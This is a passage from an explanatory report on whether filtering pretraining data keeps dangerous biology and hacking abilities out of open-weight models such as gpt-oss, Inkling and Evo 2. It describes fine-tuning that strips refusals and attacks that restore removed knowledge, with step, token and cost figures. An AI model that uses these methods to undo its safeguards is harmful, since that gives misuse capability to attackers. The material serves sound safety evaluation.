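| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

Training for hacking made little difference. The original model never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals gained nothing. Most of its failures came from poor time management, trouble with its tools and giving up too early. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. These results suggest that filtering out hacking material would have done little to limit this model, because it mainly lacked general skill.

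OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because of these results. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. If anything, the comparison overstates gpt-oss's advantage, because the researchers did not give the other open models the same malicious training.

#### What the test shows about filtering

Wallace and colleagues also checked whether halving gpt-oss's biology data had mattered. They removed refusals from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, and compared it with gpt-oss. The two did about equally well in biology, so the reduction had no substantial effect.

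The researchers see one possible benefit, that an attacker might also gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. But if half the data was enough to teach the model what it needed, the simpler conclusion is that the reduction didn't protect anyone. The result doesn't contradict Deep Ignorance, whose filter tried to remove nearly all the relevant documents. The comparison is also rough, since two models can differ in many ways besides their biology data.

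The researchers did not train gpt-oss on the documents OpenAI had removed, which would have been the most direct test of the filter. They acknowledge that an attacker who did this might get further than they did. Their study therefore gives a useful estimate of what gpt-oss could do after one kind of attack, but it does not measure how long the filter's effect would last.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 working days. METR later judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent points, but criticised it for not publishing the scores at which it would rate a model as "High". Without those scores, outsiders can't tell how close gpt-oss came to that rating. Scoring below o3 did not give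 gpt-oss a wide margin of safety in biology, because o3 had already beaten experts on three of the four tests that METR discussed.

### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Other developers have since adopted this kind of test. In July 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open-weight model that uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says the company tested versions of the model with refusals suppressed to estimate what it could do without safeguards.

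Thinking Machines Lab describes its safety testing of Inkling in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company tested the model for dangerous knowledge, general misuse, and its responses to harmful requests, which spanned 17 languages and included images and sound. Four outside organisations also tested it: Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned the model to bring out its most dangerous abilities. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

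The model card gives scores for the released model but not for the versions without refusals, so readers can't check the most important part of that conclusion. The published safety scores are weak evidence of resistance to tampering. On StrongREJECT, which the card scores so that higher is safer, Inkling gets 98.6% and the eight other models get between 98.0% and 99.8%. One of them, GLM-5.2, gets 98.5%, yet its successor lost its refusals in Anthropic's test. Thinking Machines Lab advises against relying on refusals alone and recommends that companies add separate filters to their products, but an attacker running a private copy would leave those filters out.

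Thinking Machines also wants to know whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence, either by filtering pretraining data or by training the model afterwards. The company calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution", and says in the model card only that its data processing may include filtering for safety. Inkling is therefore evidence about how developers decide to release a model, but not about whether filtering works in a very large one.

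OpenAI and Thinking Machines both judged their models partly against models that were already available. This makes sense for a single release, because an attacker gains little from a model no better than one already online. Over many releases, though, it can permit a large total increase in dangerous capability. If ten developers in turn each release a model that scores 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous biology, every release looks minor, but the best open model's score has risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

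### What it costs to teach the missing knowledge

A determined attacker can train a filtered model on the material removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues accept this and say that 10,000 training steps is not very much. Their longest attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands.

O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the harder thing to get. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, even though they cover only fairly harmless related knowledge. An attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Wallace and colleagues similarly note that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. But nobody has established how much data an attacker needs or how good it must be, so this argument about cost is plausible but untested.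 O'Brien and colleagues also withheld the documents they had filtered out, as a precaution.

The best measurements come from small models and from medicine. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data of four models, then fine-tuned them on medical papers. They counted how many fine-tuning tokens each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

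| Model size | Document filtering | Filtering and unlearning (RMU) | Token filtering | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224M | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521M | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030M | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

The largest model with document filtering needed only about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, roughly the length of a novel, although its pretraining had used about 20 billion. The filtered Deep Ignorance models resisted 305 million. The two studies measured different things, which probably explains much of the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, while the WMDP questions require particular facts. The unfiltered models in the medical study were also small, so the filtered ones could match them more easily. Still, the result shows that very little fine-tuning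 can restore some of what filtering removed.

The last column shows Glarou and Jaggi's own method. Every 50 steps of pretraining, they train the model on some of the removed documents to make it worse at predicting medical text. An attacker needed only about 2 million tokens against the largest model tested, though that was 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size. The method barely affected predictions of general text, but it made the largest model somewhat worse at biology than filtering alone did. A longer attack erased its advantage over token filtering on medical questions. Nobody has yet tried it on a large model or on knowledge about weapons.

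Filtering has failed more clearly in models trained on genetic sequences instead of text. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a model that predicts DNA, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that researchers fine-tuned the 7B version on related viruses. Within 50 steps, which took under an hour on one graphics processor, it could predict the excluded kind of virus about as well as the harmless sequences it had trained on. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found signs that, even before fine-tuning, the model's activations held information about a virus's virulence.

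Related viruses share much of their genetic sequence, so a model can infer much about one from others. The facts in a laboratory protocol may be harder to infer from general biology, which could be why filtering has lasted longer in language models. If so, filtering should protect better against facts that are rare and hard to guess than against abilities that a model can build from the remaining data.

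The missing knowledge also has to be added only once. METR notes that OpenAI's test did not consider that a biology company might retrain gpt-oss for its own work and release the result. A novice could then download a model that already had the knowledge, just as people now download models whose refusals have been removed.
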